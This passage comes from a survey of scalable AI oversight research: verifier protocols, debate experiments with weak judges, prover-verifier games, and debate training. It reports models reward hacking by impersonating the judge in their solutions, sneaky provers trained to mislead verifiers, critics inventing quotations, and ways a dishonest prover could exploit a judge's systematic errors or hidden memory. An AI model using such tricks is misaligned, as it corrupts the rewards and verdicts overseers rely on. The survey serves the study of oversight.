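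The task also didn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol would be useful for circuits that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, but their circuit did neither. The experiment shows that the protocol can run with reasonable resources, but not that real oversight tasks are robust enough for it.

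A second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography in Flock, a fast proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle. Replacing Flock's cryptographic commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because the security level was lower. Flock makes each attempt at cheating extremely unlikely to succeed because a prover working alone can keep trying until a false proof passes. The level can be lower under live questioning because the prover gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees it if that attempt fails.

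### What the verifier must control

If a model can keep notes in an outside file that the verifier doesn't restore, it can look up the earlier questions and its answers to them. It can then pass every round of the clause-variable game, as a prover with a memory does. A verifier that uses a model over the internet can't rule this out, because the provider controls the machine. A verifier that runs the model on its own machines still has to copy the model's state before every question, and the measurements don't include this copying.

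All these protocols also require an explicit description of the computation. The audit is easy to describe, because it consists of asking the expert about every contract and counting the answers. But nobody can write down such a procedure for deciding whether a research proposal is promising. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people can't describe step by step, and which realistic tasks are robust.

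### Signed answers

Even the original audit can be verified with one untrusted prover under a different assumption. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) assume that the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that their signatures are valid and that the claimed output follows from them.

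The dishonest provers in the earlier impossibility results changed one answer and otherwise behaved honestly. That fails here because the prover has no signature for the changed answer. The computation doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier doesn't need an honest opponent. But the verifier must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. The proof also assumes that certain hash functions are secure, so it holds only against provers with limited computing power.

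Chiesa and colleagues designed the method mainly for confidential data. For example, an employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records behind that judgement. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, neither a single prover nor a debate can provide such privacy for every computation, even if the verifier is allowed to do as much work as the computation requires.

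In the audit, signatures would save the buyer's time but not the expert's. The prover needs a signed judgement for every contract, so the expert must still spend 85 hours reading all 1,024. The method makes more sense when answers take little work to produce, as with a database on trusted hardware, or when many buyers can rely on the same signed judgements.

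## Weak judges tested with critics and debaters

The proofs for debate assume that an opponent can find the error and that the judge gets the last small question right. Experiments show how often real models and people do so. The simplest experiments involve no training and test only whether a second model helps a judge reach the right verdict.

Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges chose the correct answer from two options 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Human judges scored 88% and 78%. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants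 did. Some of the gain from debate came from supplying missing evidence, because the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges that could see everything the debaters saw, and found debate little better than letting the judge answer alone.

### A critic on code, logic and mathematics

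In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this harder case, in which nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model also acts as a critic, which reads the answer and decides whether to agree with it. The proposer and critic then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Neither side has to defend something it considers false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

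The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. A later forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics.

Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1 because accuracy would overrate a judge that accepts every answer. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge is also right 60.8% of the time. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, each of which combines precision and recall. The judge that always accepts scores 0.756 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

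| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
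| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy on logic and code by 14 to 16 points for three pairings and made no measurable difference for the other two. The gain depends partly on the instructions. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain on code from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy did better.

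Debate looks good on mathematics mainly because consultancy did so badly. In all three pairings, the judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did only as well as it would have without any arguments. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, adding a critic clearly helped in four of the eight pairings.

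### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Almost all of the benefit of debate was to soundness. In the three pairings on logic and code where debate helped, it reduced wrong acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. Judging by the other published scores, these are percentages of all verdicts. Since most answers were correct, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, fell much further. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the scores imply that the judge accepted about 62% of wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. It accepted about 95% of correct answers either way.

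By the earlier formula, this raises the precision of accepted answers from 81% to 89%, but the proposer solved 74% of these problems. If it had solved only 2%, with the same judge error rates, precision would have risen from 3% to 6%. A critic that halves the false acceptance rate is useful, but it doesn't remove the limit on precision for hard questions.

A commenter on the forum post objected that judges score higher on macro-F1 if they divide their verdicts evenly, so debate could raise the score just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, however often the guesser says "correct". The gains in the same three pairings were still 13 to 14 points.

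The commenter also said the set-up was more like a grader with extra steps than an adversarial debate. The critic may agree with the proposer, and neither has been told to mislead the judge. The experiment therefore shows how much criticism helps with a strong model's ordinary mistakes, but gives little evidence about the soundness error.

### When a critic helps

On logic and code, Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairings where debate helped from those where it didn't. One is that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse at this than a judge that saw only the answer, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was less than a point better, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from the critic. Every model in the study, including those in the pairings where debate failed, was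 better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make debate work.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem or only summarised the arguments. In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. With a critic present, these two judges more often summarised the disagreement without working through the problem themselves.

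These conditions resemble the assumptions behind the debate theorem, but the evidence for them is thin. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the results can't show whether either one would be enough by itself. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

Even judges that did their own checking relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because a critic tends to be wrong on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. Most of the critic's mistakes were failures to object to a wrong answer, so a critic that misses the same errors as the proposer, or colludes with it, could lead the judge to accept wrong answers. In every pairing, the judge and critic came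 from the same model family, which may make shared mistakes more common.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings on logic and code, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A critic can show that a program is wrong by naming one input on which it fails, just as it can point to the one bad contract in the audit report. These tasks hardly tested rebuttals on errors that take a longer exchange to expose, such as a wrong total. Rebuttals might also be useful in training, which the experiment didn't involve.

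### A few fact checks can mislead

In the audit, the verifier's checks are always correct and always count. The forum post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment in which neither is true. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of these countries, but it could ask another model whether they supported particular statements.

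| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure is the share of debates that the dishonest side won. The larger judge was fooled more than four times as often with one or two checks as with none. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which is based on 39.

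Some errors came from the fact checker. The larger judge once checked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker returned "no", which discredited an honest debater. In other cases, especially with the smaller judge, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of its argument.

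The checker's mistakes are partly a fault of the experiment, as the post acknowledges. The irrelevant checks point to a more general difference from the formal protocols. The judge in this experiment had to decide which claim to check and what the answer meant for the verdict, whereas the rules determine both in a debate that follows a lie down a tree.

### People who start out with the wrong belief

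Human judges bring their own opinions to a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct those opinions. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Someone who thinks this is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

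Each person in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect of debate. The group began well below 50%, so guessing again would have brought it closer to 50%. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Another group of about 127 people provides better support. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read debates and before they discussed them with others, although this gain was not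 significant after correction for multiple tests. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that debate helped people with prior beliefs, but by a smaller amount.

In this design, every mistake is a failure of both soundness and completeness, because choosing the false statement also means rejecting the true one. A verifier can trade completeness for soundness by acting only on confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the cases remained. A verifier using this threshold would accept fewer false claims but leave most true ones undecided.

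A single persuader is particularly risky for people who are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) had language models argue for true and false answers in conversation, and found that arguments for false answers were as persuasive as arguments for true ones when people had little confidence in their own view. Arguments for false answers were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, however, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In Carro and colleagues' data, unsure people seemed to gain slightly more from debate than confident ones, but the difference was not significant.

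Debate had mixed effects on model judges. With no belief assigned to them, five commercial models already chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance.

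Carro and colleagues also instructed judge models to hold false beliefs. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned belief but also to revise that belief if it heard strong reasons, so these figures may partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions. Together, the results don't support a general rule that debate fails with model judges, but they do mean a developer would have to test the particular judge it plans to use.

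### Knowing the model's answer first

Carro and colleagues' consultant argued for the false statement half the time, so a judge would be right 50% of the time by always believing it. A real assistant is usually right, which makes believing it much more tempting. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people answers from a model that was right on 75% of the questions, and told them it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

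In a preliminary experiment, 192 people talked to a model before answering difficult questions. Those who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by always agreeing with the model.

That strategy has perfect completeness and no soundness, but its overall accuracy can still look good when most answers are correct. A 2025 extended version of the paper reports that reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, catching 16 percentage points more of them adds only 4 points to overall accuracy, and rejecting about 5 points more of the correct ones cancels the gain. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false acceptance is.

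People had more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who received no suggestions.

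Researching a question made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Several participants said they concluded that the model was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence if contradictions are hard to find, as with obfuscated arguments. GPT-4's suggestions often didn't help with the search. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

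Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Much of the success of people working with the model may have come from answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

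These results don't contradict those on debate, because neither experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a debate of several rounds. They do set a harder standard for debate, which is to beat a strong model that freely chooses and defends its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had done this. Cross-examination also needs more testing with people. According to *Cognitive Science*, a page of UK AISI's research agenda, recent experiments on human debate have not used it. One difficulty is that an experimenter can't restore a human debater to an earlier state of mind.

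### Tolerating errors in unknown places

The judges above made systematic mistakes. People leaned towards what they already believed or what a usually reliable model told them. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the oracle's answers are correct, or random around a correct probability.

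In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a way to relax this assumption. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, the opponent chooses a rule that flags at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. If the debate reaches a flagged question, the opponent may replace the judge's answer with its own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when it has an argument that would hold no matter which fraction ε of the answers were wrong.

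In the audit, suppose the expert misreads contract 613 and would say that it permits the sale. In an ordinary debate, the opponent leads the expert to that contract and loses. If the opponent may overrule the expert on one of the 1,024 contracts, it can flag 613 and correct the answer, which restores soundness. But when the report is true, a dishonest opponent can flag any good contract and declare it bad, so completeness is lost. The modified audit asks whether at least half of the contracts permit the sale, so it tolerates false flags much better. If 717 contracts permit the sale, an opponent that may reverse 204 answers still leaves 513, one more than the 512 required.

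A judge's error rate depends on which questions it is measured on. An expert may misread only one in a thousand of the contracts they normally review, but a dishonest prover that knows which clause causes the misreading can put its lie there every time, and the debate will then end on a contract that the expert misreads. Irving points out that trained debaters could lead judges towards very strange questions, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make the protocol safe. Developers can observe which questions the debates end on, but they would still have to assume that judges answer most of those correctly.

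The opponent's rule may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of the opponent instead. The verifier queries the copy to find out which questions it would flag, restoring it each time as in a rewindable proof. Testing it on random questions from μ shows whether it flags too many. However, the copy must have its whole strategy worked out before the debate begins.

A commenter on the proposal feared that it would reject far too many true claims. The questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all the questions in μ, so an opponent that chooses its rule after hearing the claim could flag every relevant question and win. The 1,024 contracts, for example, are a negligible share of the questions a lawyer might be asked in a career. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. One reply was that larger teams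 with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That method bases ε on what the protocol can tolerate, so the judge's real error rate could still be higher.

### Juries

Using several judges is a more familiar remedy. The best-known argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews. If every judge is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. With judges who are right 61% of the time, a jury of three is right 66% of the time and a jury of 101 about 99%. If the probability is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less reliable, so a jury of 101 is almost always wrong on a question that each judge gets right only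 39% of the time.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Majority votes among people who had read the same debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since individuals reached about 61% after reading one. Discussion among jurors didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

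Voting brought no significant gain to juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and seven copies were not significantly better than three. This would be expected if the copies share mistakes, as the top judges pooled by Laddha and colleagues did. Making three copies discuss a debate until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority usually gave way. In juries that didn't have to agree, judges with the correct view gave way more often than those with the wrong one.

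Mixed juries of seven, drawn from five different models with different assigned personalities, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personalities together, so they can't tell which mattered. They also didn't test voting in mixed juries. Their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the juries never faced the case Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider crucial, in which a debater looks for the questions that most jurors get wrong.

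Because debate leaves only one contract to read in the audit, the verifier could afford to have 19 experts judge it instead of having one expert judge 20 contracts. If each expert independently misreads a contract 10% of the time, a majority of the 19 would be wrong about once in 250,000 cases. But if they all learned the same mistaken reading of a clause, a dishonest prover needs only one contract containing that clause to fool them all.

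## Training models against a weak judge

A developer can try to prevent reward hacking by retraining the verifier on the wrong answers that fooled it, but this requires problems with known answers. The developer can also leave the verifier unchanged and train a second model to expose mistakes in the first model's answers. This doesn't require known answers, but the second model is also rewarded for persuading the verifier.

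### Training the verifier too

A prover-verifier game trains both the prover and the verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI set up such a game with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), following an earlier proposal by Anil and colleagues. They used grade-school math problems with known answers. A single prover model earned a high reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

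Completeness in this game requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept each of its solutions. This is stricter than the textbook definition because the prover must also find the right answer. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same class could produce, which is weaker than the usual requirement, which covers all provers.

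Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game is in a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would find and use it, and the verifier would lose points. A verifier that takes this into account does better by rejecting every wrong solution. But the theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions and that it finds its best response. Real language models don't fully meet either assumption, so the experiment tests how close training can get to the equilibrium.

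In each round, the verifier first learned from a mixture of solutions by the starting model and all provers from earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. The prover then trained against this verifier until its sneaky solutions were as convincing as its helpful ones. Both models restarted from their original weights in the next round, so only the verifier's training examples carried over.

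A version of the reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover by its style without learning any mathematics.

With the better reward, sneaky provers needed more training in each round to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers, with three different rewards, to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. This is good evidence of soundness against provers trained in these three ways, but Kirchner and colleagues know of no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in the family.

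Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

### The price of legible answers

The small verifier was a stand-in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also asked human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and the contractors judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's.

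The prover trained to write solutions that can be checked solved fewer problems than the prover rewarded only for correct answers, about 60% compared with about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. A user who wants checkable solutions gives up the right answer to about one problem in five.

The game also trains the sneaky prover to deceive more skillfully. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at spotting its mistakes over successive rounds, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

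Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, argue that the legibility tax arises because one model has to solve the problem and explain the solution at the same time. They first trained a solver only for correctness. Then they trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work without changing the answer, so that a small verifier could check it. On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game.

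That comparison probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover couldn't reason before it wrote its proof, which may account for much of its low score. They also didn't have people judge the translations, but only observed that they became shorter and better structured. The experiment therefore shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but not that it makes the result easier for people to check.

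### Letting the verifier ask questions

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, as with a written proof. Hammond and Adam-Day extended the game to longer exchanges and to several provers, and compared which problems each protocol could decide in theory.

| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | One | Two | NP |
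| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | Two | MA |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Several | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover neural interactive proof | Two, isolated, with the same aim | Several | NEXP |

The results in the last two rows depend on IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP, which fail when the verifier has to consult an oracle. We can therefore expect little from these results on tasks that depend on human judgement.

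Hammond and Adam-Day prove that an equilibrium of the original game need not be a valid proof system when the players can use a wider range of strategies. For the neural interactive proof, equilibria and valid proof systems coincide if the players' losses measure the verifier's worst error over all inputs. The same holds with two isolated provers if they can agree on a joint strategy beforehand. The experiments used average error for training instead, so they test whether ordinary training produces protocols like those in the theorems.

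In the first experiment, small neural networks learned to tell whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. The verifier became almost perfect when it could question one prover over several rounds, and no other protocol helped. A good strategy is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. A verifier that can't send messages can't use this strategy, and the researchers think the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Questioning helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the problem alone.

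In the second experiment, each Python exercise came with a correct program and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing only seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds on exchanges that had ended in a correct verdict. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one prover or two isolated provers gave the largest gains in accuracy, around 11%.

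To get closer to the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each exchange ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Two isolated provers left the fewest of these errors. This measure is more relevant to soundness than average accuracy because repeating the exchange can't remove such errors. But it also counts wrong rejections and covers only the programs in the test set.

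The training method accounted for part of the ranking. Debate and the lone verifier both started out rejecting too many programs, and learning only from correct verdicts made this worse. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answers during training reduced persistent errors in every protocol and helped debate in particular.

### Fixed models that may decline to answer

*Trust but Verify* tests a similar exchange without any training. The prover breaks its answer into three to five sub-claims, and the verifier can accept, reject or challenge the least convincing one. The exchange lasts up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

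With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system reported 77% of its answers to 198 GPQA questions. Of the reported answers, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of those it withheld. These figures imply that the verifier accepted about 84% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. A simpler method, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system reported only unanimous answers, was more precise. It reported answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The exchange with a verifier used fewer model calls, about three per question instead of eight.

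The same pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Only 15.2% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 22.3% of the others. The verifier accepted about 23% of correct answers and 33% of wrong ones. A proof system requires the verifier to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, so repeating the exchange would make the verdict worse. The researchers attribute this result to Haiku challenging the claims it partly understood and accepting the ones it couldn't evaluate.

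With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers to these questions were again correct more often than the rest (59.0% versus 31.0%). The theorems assume that the verifier can answer the small questions it checks, and these results show what happens when it can't. They don't test soundness against a dishonest prover, because the prover always defended the answer it considered best.

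### A frozen judge and a trained critic

Many tasks have no answer key that a verifier could learn from. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training with a judge that is weaker than the model it supervises and never improves. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model's verdicts provide the reward.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The larger model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but kept them out of the training rewards, except in one comparison run.

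In the debate condition, the model learned to play both a proposer, which writes a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. The judge read the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline condition, the judge saw the solution without a critique.

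| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers shows roughly how much a perfect judge could achieve. It beat the lone judge by 4.7 percentage points, and debate beat the lone judge by 2.1. The share of the gap that debate recovered, calculated from the unrounded figures, is

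(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is uncertain because the gap is small and the researchers trained on correct answers only once. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, debate would have recovered 37% or 57%. The difference between debate and the lone judge is better supported because it rests on four runs of one and three of the other. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

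Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. After the peak, accuracy began to fall with a lone judge while the reward kept rising, but it levelled off near its peak with debate.

Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training could delay reward hacking even without a critic, although it would not obviously raise the peak.

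Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.77. If the proposer learns to get half of its wrong solutions accepted, the coefficient drops to 0.44, although 78% of the verdicts are still right. In their experiments, the coefficient fell steadily with the lone judge and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

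### How the lone judge was fooled

The proposer that faced a lone judge learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the proposer's steps.

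Training moves towards such tricks when they get a higher average reward than honest attempts. Suppose an honest attempt is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of ordinary wrong ones. The average reward for an honest attempt is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the judge accepts 95% of solutions that impersonate it, whether they are right or not, the average reward for impersonation is 0.95. If a critic exposes the trick and reduces its success rate to 20%, honest attempts again get the higher reward, even if the judge's other mistakes remain.

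Tricks of this kind also carry over easily to new problems. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, it did noticeably better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The reward it earned from a judge carried over much more fully. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on most others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough to spoil a whole training run.

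Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The proposer fooled this judge sooner. A critique helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more, though a reply did not help the normal judge. With the critique and reply, training against the weakened judge gave nearly the same accuracy on new problems as training against the normal judge with a critique alone.

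This supports the idea that a debate can make up for a judge's limits, but the arguments differed from those described in the theory. The critic often invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading the reply.

The experiment doesn't narrow the dispute to one small question, which is the part of debate the theorems rely on most. The judge instead had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a wrong step doesn't settle this, since a faulty solution can still end with the right number, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem.

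The theorems also assume that the debaters are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as without it. The researchers consider this a mild test because an instruction is much easier to override than an aim acquired in earlier training.

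Collusion is harder to rule out. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that debate training should start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and that the training rewards then discourage them from learning to collude.

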